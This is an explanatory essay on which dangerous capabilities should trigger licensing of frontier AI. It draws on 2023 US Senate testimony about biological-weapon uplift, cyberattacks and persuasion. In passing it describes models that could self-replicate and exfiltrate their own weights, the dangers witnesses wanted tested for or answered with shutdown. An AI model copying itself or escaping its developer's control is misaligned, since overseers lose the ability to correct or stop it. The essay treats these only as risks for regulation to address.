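# Which dangerous capabilities should trigger licensing of frontier AI models: the biological and cyber cases put to the US Senate in 2023

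## What is a licence for an AI model, and what would trigger it?

A licence for an AI model is permission from a public authority to train the model, to release it, or both. The licensed activity is unlawful without a licence, and the authority can revoke the licence. Proposals for such licences concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any AI model can do.

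Licensing AI models came before the US Senate in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March, and the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held its first hearing on rules for AI on 16 May. In July, the White House announced voluntary safety pledges from seven companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI by prior approval, records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both told senators they favoured licensing.

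A licensing law cannot sensibly cover all AI, which includes spam filters and film recommendation systems. It needs a trigger, which is the condition under which a model or its developer must have a licence. The triggers proposed in 2023 were dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why developers cannot say in advance what a model will do

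A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. To build one, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the data well. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, so a law aimed at frontier models would apply to only a small group.

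Developers can forecast one property of a planned model quite well. This is its loss, roughly its error rate at predicting the training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most common formula, which dates from 2022:

$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. As N and D grow, the loss falls smoothly towards e.

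A regulator cares less about a model's loss than about whether the model can do a particular task, which is much harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, followed no clear trend, or stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose sharply. Small changes in the experiment could turn one pattern into another. These were ordinary tests of language and reasoning, so the 39% should not be assumed to hold for weapons work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging results from controlled experiments, in which accuracy followed a simple curve in the amount of training computation, but also studies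 in which post-training left models trained with similar amounts of computation with very different abilities.

Researchers disagree about how real the sudden jumps are. Some call them a mirage created by the scoring. A model's ability to do sums seems to appear suddenly when researchers mark its answers right or wrong, but the same models improve gradually when the marks reflect how close each answer came. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, replied that right-or-wrong is often what matters (a self-driving car crashes or it does not), and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure will predict the result. This matters for a licensing law because the law has to depend on whether a model can do the dangerous thing, and evidence that it is getting closer does not settle that.

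A model's abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that models solve harder problems when asked to reason step by step, and customers can train a released model further on their own data or connect it to a search engine. Tests before release miss some of these gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results in such tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real-world use.

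### How a licence differs from other duties

A hypothetical company, Alder, plans to train a model larger than any on the market. Its legal duties would depend on which regulatory tool lawmakers choose.

Under *registration*, Alder files a form with a government office. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who ran a series of workshops on frontier regulation for two Washington think tanks, suggested that the form might include the amount of training computation, the main facts about the data and design, the test results, and the security measures in place. They would have made it illegal to sell or use an unregistered model. Registration still differs from a licence because the office cannot refuse a complete form, even if its contents are alarming.

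*Disclosure* requires Alder to publish information about its model or give it to officials, whether or not there is a register. *Mandatory testing* requires it to look for dangerous abilities before release, but a law that required only testing would let Alder release the model whatever the results. In an *audit*, outsiders check Alder's tests and working practices against a standard. If the standard is binding, an authority can fine Alder for failing to meet it.

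Under *liability*, Alder has no requirements to meet beforehand. If someone uses the model to do harm, the victims sue, and a court decides whether Alder must pay. The threat of a lawsuit may make Alder careful, but it works poorly where the damage is too large for any company to pay for. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate development only for harms on that scale, where a remedy afterwards would be insufficient.

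Under a *licence*, Alder must apply and wait for a decision. The authority can refuse, attach conditions, or grant permission and revoke it later. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which argues for a register and against licences for now, distinguishes standards, which govern how companies carry on an activity, from licensing, which governs who may carry it on at all. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law paper that opposes licensing, treats licensing and prohibition as two aspects of the same thing. That description is fair, because Alder is under a ban until the authority grants permission.

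Licensing regimes in other industries usually include lighter duties as well. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks need permission to operate, and they must also report regularly to the government and follow safety rules. A law can require testing without licensing, but a licensing authority would probably need test results to decide whether to grant a licence.

Revoking a licence may not stop people from using the model, a problem drug regulators do not face to the same degree. If Alder has published the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone may have a copy. Withdrawing the licence would then stop Alder from running the model, but not anyone else who has a copy. Parameters can also spread without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several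 websites.

Toner and Fist thought that the US government could start on registration immediately. They thought it was too early to require licences for training frontier systems, or to require particular tests by law, because the agencies lacked expertise and there was no agreed set of tests.

### The four parts of a trigger

Any licensing trigger has to specify what is measured, what level counts, who decides whether a model has reached that level, and what happens if it has. People debating licensing often settle only one or two of these.

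Two measures dominate the discussion. A *compute threshold* is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Alder's engineers plan this number before training starts, so everyone can know early whether the law applies. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example. However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do or help a person do. It addresses the danger directly, but someone has to examine the model for dangerous abilities before anyone knows whether the law requires that examination. Toner and Fist recorded other suggestions from their workshops, including a model's score on standard tests, its financial cost or energy use, and how many people use it.

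A threshold is harder to set for capabilities than for computation. "Helps with biological weapons" doesn't set one, since a good university library helps too. Researchers therefore use the term *uplift* for how much better people do a task with a model than with the other means they have, such as the internet. Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using the internet, and that 30 of 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 10 people in 100. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and knowledge allow. If those 10 extra people still cannot obtain the materials they would need to do harm, the model adds little marginal risk despite the uplift. Anderljung and colleagues include this comparison in their standard, under which a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk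 of harm over what people could do without it.

Alder could decide whether its model triggers the licence requirement, or the decision could go to an auditor whom Alder pays or to a public agency with its own staff and access to the model. Someone must also write the list of dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues considered leaving this to an expert regulator who would revise the list over time. They saw a risk that the list would be too rigid for a fast-moving field, or that the regulator would gradually expand it until it covered harmless work. Lawmakers could guard against such expansion by writing into the statute the factors that the regulator must weigh.

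What follows can be anything from a form to a ban. The white paper sketches a scale:

- If assessors find severe risk very unlikely, the developer releases the model with no extra restrictions.
- If they find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer watches the released model closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keeps its parameters away from high-risk parties.
- If they find severe risks alongside safe uses, the developer adds safeguards such as identity checks on customers.
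- If they find severe risks that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

The more serious the consequence of crossing a threshold, the more accurate the measurement has to be. A crude threshold does little damage if crossing it means an afternoon of paperwork, but it would be hard to defend if it stopped a company from selling its product.

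### The white paper of July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues gave the licensing debate much of its vocabulary. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word *could* matters because many of the precautions they wanted, such as assessing risk before training, apply before anyone has established what the model can do.

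The paper's examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm". The biological example specifies a user and a task, so one can at least imagine a test for it, while the cyber example specifies neither. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program built only to find toxic molecules, on the grounds that more targeted laws would suit them better.

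Three difficulties made these models a special case in the authors' view. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. In response they proposed three building blocks:

- a process for setting safety standards and keeping them current;
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers;
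- mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards.

Licensing appears only in the last of these, as the strictest of three options. The other two are voluntary certification and an authority with the power to punish breaches. The paper distinguishes a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop it, and notes that a government could license either the activity or the company.

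*Frontier AI Regulation* argued for licensing cautiously. It said licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Its co-authors did not think any model yet released had the kind of capabilities they feared. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as Toner and Fist later did. (Fist was an author of both documents.) Being named as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. In their own summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now", and said it was healthy for readers to suspect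 a bias towards the companies that employed some of their co-authors.

### The voluntary commitments

President Biden presented the companies' pledges in a speech on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The text of the pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. In the most relevant one, the companies promised internal and external red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its dangers. They said they would give significant attention to how a model might lower the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and how it might help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also promised to guard unreleased parameters against theft and to publish reports on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had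 run. Eight more companies joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Where the pledges mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful" than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. This trigger was based on general ability, with the threshold set at the existing frontier. The pledges included no method for comparing two models' overall power and named nobody to make the comparison, so the judgement fell to the company that wanted to release the model. They also included no penalty for a company that judged wrongly.

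## Which capabilities did witnesses tell the Senate should need a licence?

In the Senate hearings of May and July 2023, only Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed specific capabilities that should require a licence: the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and the ability to help create new biological agents. He named them only because a senator would not wait for a written answer. The other witnesses supported licences, tests or a new agency, or argued for a different approach, but did not say which capabilities should make a licence necessary.

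Altman testified on 16 May alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded AI companies and was well known for criticising the field's methods. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, shows that senators spent most of the morning on other dangers, such as election misinformation, lost jobs, privacy and copyright. Near the end, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the harms he had noted and asked whether he had missed any. He named lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks.

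### Graham's questions on a licence and an agency

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities", but he did not say which capabilities. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, then asked the witnesses to say plainly whether they wanted a licence and an agency to issue it.

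Graham said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how companies build them and issues the licences. He asked Altman whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He began another sentence, "We think any", but Graham moved on before he could say which systems he meant. Graham then asked whether the best way to oversee the companies was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one, and Marcus said "Absolutely".

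Montgomery wanted Congress to build on the regulators it already had, and did not think the United States needed an agency for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she said that some of them potentially should, and went back to arguing that Congress should first define the risks. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think that perhaps the most transformative technology ever needed no agency.

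Later in the morning, Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, pointed out to her that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. She said she could. When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out what the right agency would be, she replied that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks, and finished with "So, yes." By the end of the hearing, IBM was therefore less opposed to a new agency than its exchange with Graham suggests.

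Graham advised the committee to create an agency that could give AI companies a licence and take it away. He thought a company that might be "taken out of business" would have a good reason to behave well. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

The senators and Altman used "licence" to mean different things. In his opening statement, Altman described a licence that a company would need for each model above some threshold. Graham meant a licence for the company to operate at all. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, later said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing, just as nobody builds a reactor without a licence. Altman called this a great analogy, but Welch's rule, taken literally, would cover every AI system, including the small ones Altman had asked senators to leave alone.

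The nuclear comparison also depends on the licensing authority having something definite to check, and an agency licensing AI models in 2023 would have had no number comparable to those used for reactors. A second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records the 25 July testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. As he recalled it, a reactor's designer originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and the requirement later rose to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. Designers can calculate this because they understand the materials and the physics. Russell said AI researchers were only in the "infant stages" of a similar understanding.

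Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, was concerned that the agency would lack money and scientific expertise. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, and told the May witnesses that without these resources, even ten new agencies would be outmatched by the companies' scientists.

Hawley preferred lawsuits. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, so Congress should instead give anyone harmed by generative AI a clear right to sue the company. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but he thought it too slow to be the main remedy, since a case can take a decade or more.

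### The capabilities Altman named

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman gave him three:

- a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence;
- a set of safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment;
- audits by independent experts, who would say whether the model met the standards.

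Altman gave the example of testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get its own parameters out of the developer's computers to run somewhere else. He offered to send Kennedy a long list of other tests.

In this answer, Altman treated self-replication as a test of whether a finished model could go into use, not as a trigger for a licence. The developer would already need a licence because its project was above "a certain scale of capabilities". A licensing law could use a capability either way. If self-replication were the trigger, a model that could copy itself would need a licence and might get one, but under the test Altman described, that model would fail and its developer could not deploy it.

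Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. She had asked about a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, and Altman agreed that Congress could require labels on generated images without creating a licensing agency. He wanted licensing as the technology approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of mental work), "not for what these models are capable of today". He added that getting there might take a long time.

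Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, said any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman gave two options. The easiest was a compute threshold, though it would have to change over time and might have to come down as researchers found ways to get the same ability from less computation. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. The law would require a licence for any model able to do "X, Y, and Z", and Congress would decide what those were. Open-source developers, individual researchers and start-ups working on less capable models could carry on under a different framework.

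Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities he would propose. Altman said he would rather follow up with the senator's office than answer off the cuff, but Ossoff told him to answer anyway, since Altman was not making law. Altman then said that a model that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" would be a good threshold, and that one that could help create "novel biological agents" would be a great one. He added "things like that", and Ossoff changed the subject.

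Altman answered written questions after the hearing. The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record names Richard Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis as the senators who sent them. Ossoff is not among them, so if Altman ever sent him the more considered list, he did not do so in reply to the committee's written questions.

The witness improvised this list of licensing triggers, so it would be unfair to read it as a draft statute. But it was the only such list the senators heard from a witness that day, and both items have problems that a statute would have to solve.

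Altman did not say how persuasive a model would have to be to need a licence, or suggest a comparison for judging it. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus had pointed senators to a study, not yet peer-reviewed, entitled *Interacting with Opinionated Language Models Changes Users' Views*. Advertisements, sermons and newspaper columns influence beliefs, and so did the models of 2023. On a literal reading of Altman's wording, GPT-4 would probably have needed a licence already, yet he had just told Hirono that licensing was not for existing models. The two statements are consistent only if the threshold is a higher level of persuasion, such as a model that changes people's minds more often than a skilled human campaigner does.

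Help with biological agents is a narrower test because it names a task. But Altman's wording covers only "novel" agents, so it would exclude a model that helped only with known pathogens, even though someone who makes a known pathogen may kill as many people as someone who invents a new one. The definition would also need to specify how much a model must add to what a person could already do.

Altman's answer to Ossoff did not mention cyberattacks. Marcus came closest to discussing them when he told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the security risks before anyone released such a product.

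### Marcus's review before mass release

Marcus wanted the number of users to determine which models needed review. He based at least part of his proposed system on the Food and Drug Administration. He told Hirono that before a wide release, a developer should have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would check it, and the developer would get a licence only if they were satisfied. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. When Durbin asked which part of the government could do this work, Marcus said that many agencies could help but that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation. He wanted an international agency as well.

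He kept returning to the figure of 100 million people. If a company was going to introduce something to that many users, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". A release to a million people, or even 10 million, might go ahead first, because any problems would come to light while still fairly small.

This trigger is easy to apply because a company knows how many customers it has, and an official can check the figure without testing the model. It also suits the dangers from unreliable systems that worried Marcus most in May: invented facts, bad medical advice, and chatbots acting as therapists for people in distress. The damage from these grows roughly in line with the number of users.

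A licensing rule based on the number of users works badly for weapons risks. One determined person with access could be enough to cause a disaster, so a trial with a million users might include someone the law was meant to stop. And when a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can count the users.

### What the July witnesses wanted

By 25 July the companies had made their pledges at the White House. Blumenthal called the pledges "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He then listed the standards around which he thought senators were building a bipartisan consensus:

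- a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development";
- testing and auditing by objective third parties or, preferably, by the new agency;
- legal limits on certain uses of AI related to elections and nuclear warfare;
- transparency about the limits and use of models, including watermarks, labels, disclosure when AI is in use, and access to data for researchers.

Licensing came first on the list, but Blumenthal did not define "high-risk". He proposed licensing companies, as Graham had, whereas Altman had described a threshold for models. The three witnesses that day agreed with Blumenthal that government had to act, but they did not agree on how.

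Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI and who founded the Mila institute in Quebec, called for licensing people as well as organisations. Licence holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to allow independent audits. The rules would also restrict systems that posed an unacceptable risk. Licensing people would reach further than licensing companies, because a researcher who lost a personal licence could not continue the same work for a different employer.

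Bengio did not name a capability threshold, and his testimony suggests why he might have thought one inadequate. He told senators to consider four things about any AI system: who has access to it, whether it acts as its makers intend, how much intellectual power it has, and how much it can affect the world, either directly or through people. A capability threshold mostly measures intellectual power, but the same model could be fairly safe in a closed laboratory and dangerous with an internet connection and a million anonymous users.

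He also thought that Congress could not write every protection into a statute, because nobody knew what rules the country would need in one, two or three years. He wanted a single, agile agency. He said the government should define a dangerous system and keep changing the definition, because the companies that had signed the pledges probably each had their own. This would keep the list from becoming outdated, but Congress would be passing a licensing law without settling what needed a licence.

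Russell briefly supported licensing, along with third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, all of which senators had already discussed. His own proposals were mostly about how to respond when a system does something it shouldn't. He wanted a switch to turn off any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and compulsory recall for systems that broke the rules, whether by defaming real people or by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

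Russell named more dangerous acts than Altman did, including one in the cyber field. But in his scheme these acts would lead to a model's removal rather than determine whether its developer needed permission. The regulator would respond to what a model had done and would not have to predict what it might do. That is probably good enough for defamation but could come too late for biological weapons. Russell did, however, expect the threat of a recall to make companies more careful from the start.

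In his spoken testimony, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked that new and more powerful models pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, but he did not ask for a licence. Third parties and national security experts in government would run some of the tests. His most urgent concern was that models would soon help many more people to misuse biology. The tests could also cover misinformation and, later, models that copied themselves without human help. He warned that any regulatory system would become "a rubber stamp" without good measurements.

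He told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency to run the tests or gave more authority to existing ones, as long as it acted quickly. He would aim to have rules for the biological risks in place in 2025 or 2026, and saw some chance that they would be necessary by 2024. Bengio and Russell both thought a single national agency was essential. One of Bengio's reasons was that the United States needed to speak with one voice in talks with other countries. Russell expected AI to produce most of the country's economic output one day, and could not see how such a technology could go without an overall regulator.

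Amodei's proposal was closer to licensing than an ordinary testing requirement is, because models would have to pass the tests. A developer could not release a model until some person or body decided that it had passed. Amodei described the best outcome as "basically prior restraint". In effect, he was proposing that developers need a licence to release a model, though he did not call it one. Compared with what Graham and Bengio had in mind, his proposal mainly lacked a requirement for permission to train the model and a licence that a company could lose.

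Blumenthal and Hawley had turned their ideas into a framework for legislation by the time the subcommittee met again on 12 September. Miller's *Transcript* (2023) lists the witnesses that day as Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

The table compares what the six witnesses in May and July asked for.

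| Witness | Instrument | Capability or other trigger named | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Licence above a threshold, tests before deployment, independent audits | Persuasion and help with novel biological agents as triggers; self-replication as a test | A new agency, with independent auditors |
| Marcus (New York University) | Safety review before mass release, monitoring afterwards | No capability; release to about 100 million people | A new Cabinet-level agency, with outside scientists |
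| Montgomery (IBM) | Rules for high-risk uses; licences "potentially" for some tools | No capability; uses such as elections | Existing regulators, though she later accepted that a new agency might be needed |
| Bengio (Mila) | Licences for people and organisations, independent audits | No fixed list; a government definition of dangerous systems that would keep changing | A single national agency |
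| Russell (Berkeley) | Licensing and third-party testing, with recall of systems that break the rules | Breaking into computers, self-replication and help with biological weapons, as grounds for shutdown or recall | A national agency |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Tests that a model must pass before release | Biological misuse, misinformation and self-replication, as subjects for tests | A new or existing body, with third parties and national security experts |

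### Regulating uses instead of models

Montgomery instead asked Congress for what IBM called "precision regulation", rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, which would avoid having to define dangerous capabilities. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, which the government would clearly identify. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and to reach a human being if they wanted one. For riskier uses, companies would have to do impact assessments showing how their systems performed in tests for bias and how else they might affect the public.

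Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, sells a bank access to its model. If the bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, it must carry out an impact assessment and tell applicants that AI is involved. The regulators that already supervise banks enforce these rules. The bank has almost no obligations if it uses the same model to write its staff newsletter, and Alder needs no licence for either use.

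One strong argument for Montgomery's approach is that many of the harms senators raised in May depend more on how an organisation uses a system than on how powerful the system is. A bank can discriminate against borrowers with a fairly simple program that a law aimed at frontier models would not cover. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, reminded the hearing that ordinary phones already used AI to correct spelling and suggest replies, and Montgomery agreed that lawmakers should not think only about the newest generative systems. Her approach could also start sooner. She did not want Congress to delay action on present harms, such as misinformation about elections, while it designed a new agency. The European Union was already working on an AI Act that sorted uses by risk and banned some of them, and she told Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, that it fitted her approach well.

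Coons thought she was relying on weak regulators. He said the existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and she agreed. She was also vague about which uses she meant, and she named about as few dangerous uses as Altman named dangerous capabilities. When Kennedy pressed her for rules, she told him that Congress needed to "define the highest-risk uses of AI". When Blumenthal later asked each witness which areas were the most dangerous, she named misinformation.

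Hirono made the most important objection. She could not see how a law based on uses would distinguish asking an AI system for a joke from asking the same system for something that amounts to election fraud.

The objection is strong because a general-purpose model has no single use when its developer releases it. The bank in the example chose one use and can assess it. But if Alder offers its model to the public as a chatbot, each user chooses a use with each request, so Alder cannot assess "the use" in advance. It could try to work out everything users might get the model to do, but that would mean testing the model's capabilities, which Montgomery's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

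Marcus's comparison with medicines has a similar weakness. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions, so its reviewers know which benefits to weigh against which harms. A chatbot writes poems, debugs software and answers questions about viruses, so reviewers would first have to decide which benefits and harms to count.

Rules about uses also depend on users who intend to obey them. Banks, hospitals and political campaigns mostly do, because they have reputations and can be sued, but someone planning a biological attack does not. In July Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, asked Amodei what Congress could do about criminals who use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice and ask for money. Amodei supported stronger protections but pointed out that the scam was already illegal. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a company's computers are already crimes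 too, so a new law against using AI for them would give prosecutors a second offence to charge after an attack without making the attack harder to carry out.

Montgomery could have replied that the law should treat answering dangerous questions as a use and require developers to block it. That might well work, but before offering its model to anyone, Alder would have to find out which dangerous questions the model could answer and prove that the blocks held. The law would then, in effect, be regulating the model itself.

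Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a company to deploy a system that is *capable* of some harmful act, or forbid only the act. Altman said it should do both, because he believed in several layers of defence. The European Union took a similar approach. The final version of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the rules for high-risk uses that Montgomery had praised and added separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

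Montgomery's approach is better for lending, hiring and political advertising, where the organisation using the system is easy to find and has reasons to comply. It offers little protection against biological or cyber attacks, where a single hostile user might do enormous damage with a model that millions of others use harmlessly. To prevent those attacks and not just punish them, the law has to place duties on the developer before the attacker gets access.

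## What was the biological case in 2023?

The biological case put to the Senate in 2023 was a forecast about future models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators on 25 July that existing models could supply a little of the scarce knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and that models might supply the rest within two or three years. He only outlined his company's evidence. Two studies published six months later compared people using a model with people using only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

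### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. Systems that escape human control lay further off, and he thought that danger too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly. He placed biological misuse in between, as a "medium-term" risk, and asked the subcommittee to concentrate on it. His argument had four steps:

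1. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that only highly specialised people have.
2. The models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".
3. If progress continued at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless someone put safeguards in place.
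4. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

The argument depends heavily on the knowledge being scarce. In the hearing record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amodei calls this scarcity one of the things that currently keep people safe from attacks. A model that only repeated textbooks would not weaken that protection.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the month before the hearing, explains that a chatbot might do more than repeat textbooks because it can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner, and point out things the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One suggested reason for the failure is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not understand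 the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained in one reply. The paper leaves open whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects any better than a search engine did.

Amodei based his forecast on the growth of three things that, multiplied together, give a rough measure of an AI system's power. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, the speed of the chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the training methods was roughly doubling every year. Together these figures imply that power would grow by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

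None of these figures is about biology. Using them to predict that models will supply "all the missing pieces" assumes that a model acquires the missing knowledge as its training grows. That assumption is uncertain because a model's ability at a particular task is hard to forecast. The trend gave senators good reason to expect more capable models and to worry about them, but it was a weak basis for predicting when a model could supply the missing pieces.

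Amodei still gave a timeline of two to three years from the hearing, or July 2025 to July 2026. That roughly matches the deadline he gave Hawley for rules on biology, which was 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. He said "we're going to have a really bad time" if there were no restraints on AI systems by then.

### The condition about safeguards

Amodei's written forecast was that models would fill in the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left out this condition when he read his opening statement aloud. Blumenthal had already shortened the forecast in his opening remarks, saying that witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that it might be less. He later asked about a superhuman AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei's biological argument was about people misusing models, a different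 danger that would need a different test.

The condition matters because a model can contain dangerous knowledge that its users cannot access. Anthropic had trained its model, Claude, to be less likely to answer potentially harmful biological questions, and had built systems to detect and stop customers who broke its rules. If such measures worked everywhere, models could gain the knowledge Amodei forecast without any increase in attacks.

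He did not expect them to work everywhere, because attackers might build their own model, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt an open-weight model if a powerful enough one became available. He told senators that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but that he worried about where the trend was heading, since a developer cannot cut off the users of a model it has published.

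### What senators could not check

Anthropic's evidence came from six months of work with what Amodei called "world-class biosecurity experts". He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered to brief any senator privately. Anthropic had already briefed US officials and private research institutes, and he said all of them found the results disquieting.

In his testimony, Amodei did not identify the steps that Claude could fill in. He also did not say how many experts took part, how they judged the answers, how often Claude was wrong, or whether anyone had tried to find the same information without it. He gave one detail of the method when Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's experts with the graduate students another company had reportedly used. Amodei said the key in biology was to have world experts and "to zero in on a few things".

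He had a good reason to be vague, because a public list of the obstacles that a chatbot can remove would help the people he was worried about. But senators at a public hearing could not judge whether "some of these steps" meant two minor details or half of the difficult work, and outside scientists could not repeat the study. A private briefing might persuade a senator that the danger was real, but a licensing law would need a threshold that developers could read and a court could apply.

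Bartz reported for Reuters, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, that Amodei had said AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. But according to the official record, he said current tools could already help with some steps.

### Jason Matheny's warning in March

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised biological weapons with senators four months before Amodei did. His testimony to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), listed three security problems for which the country was unprepared: "the design of advanced biological weapons", new cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation.

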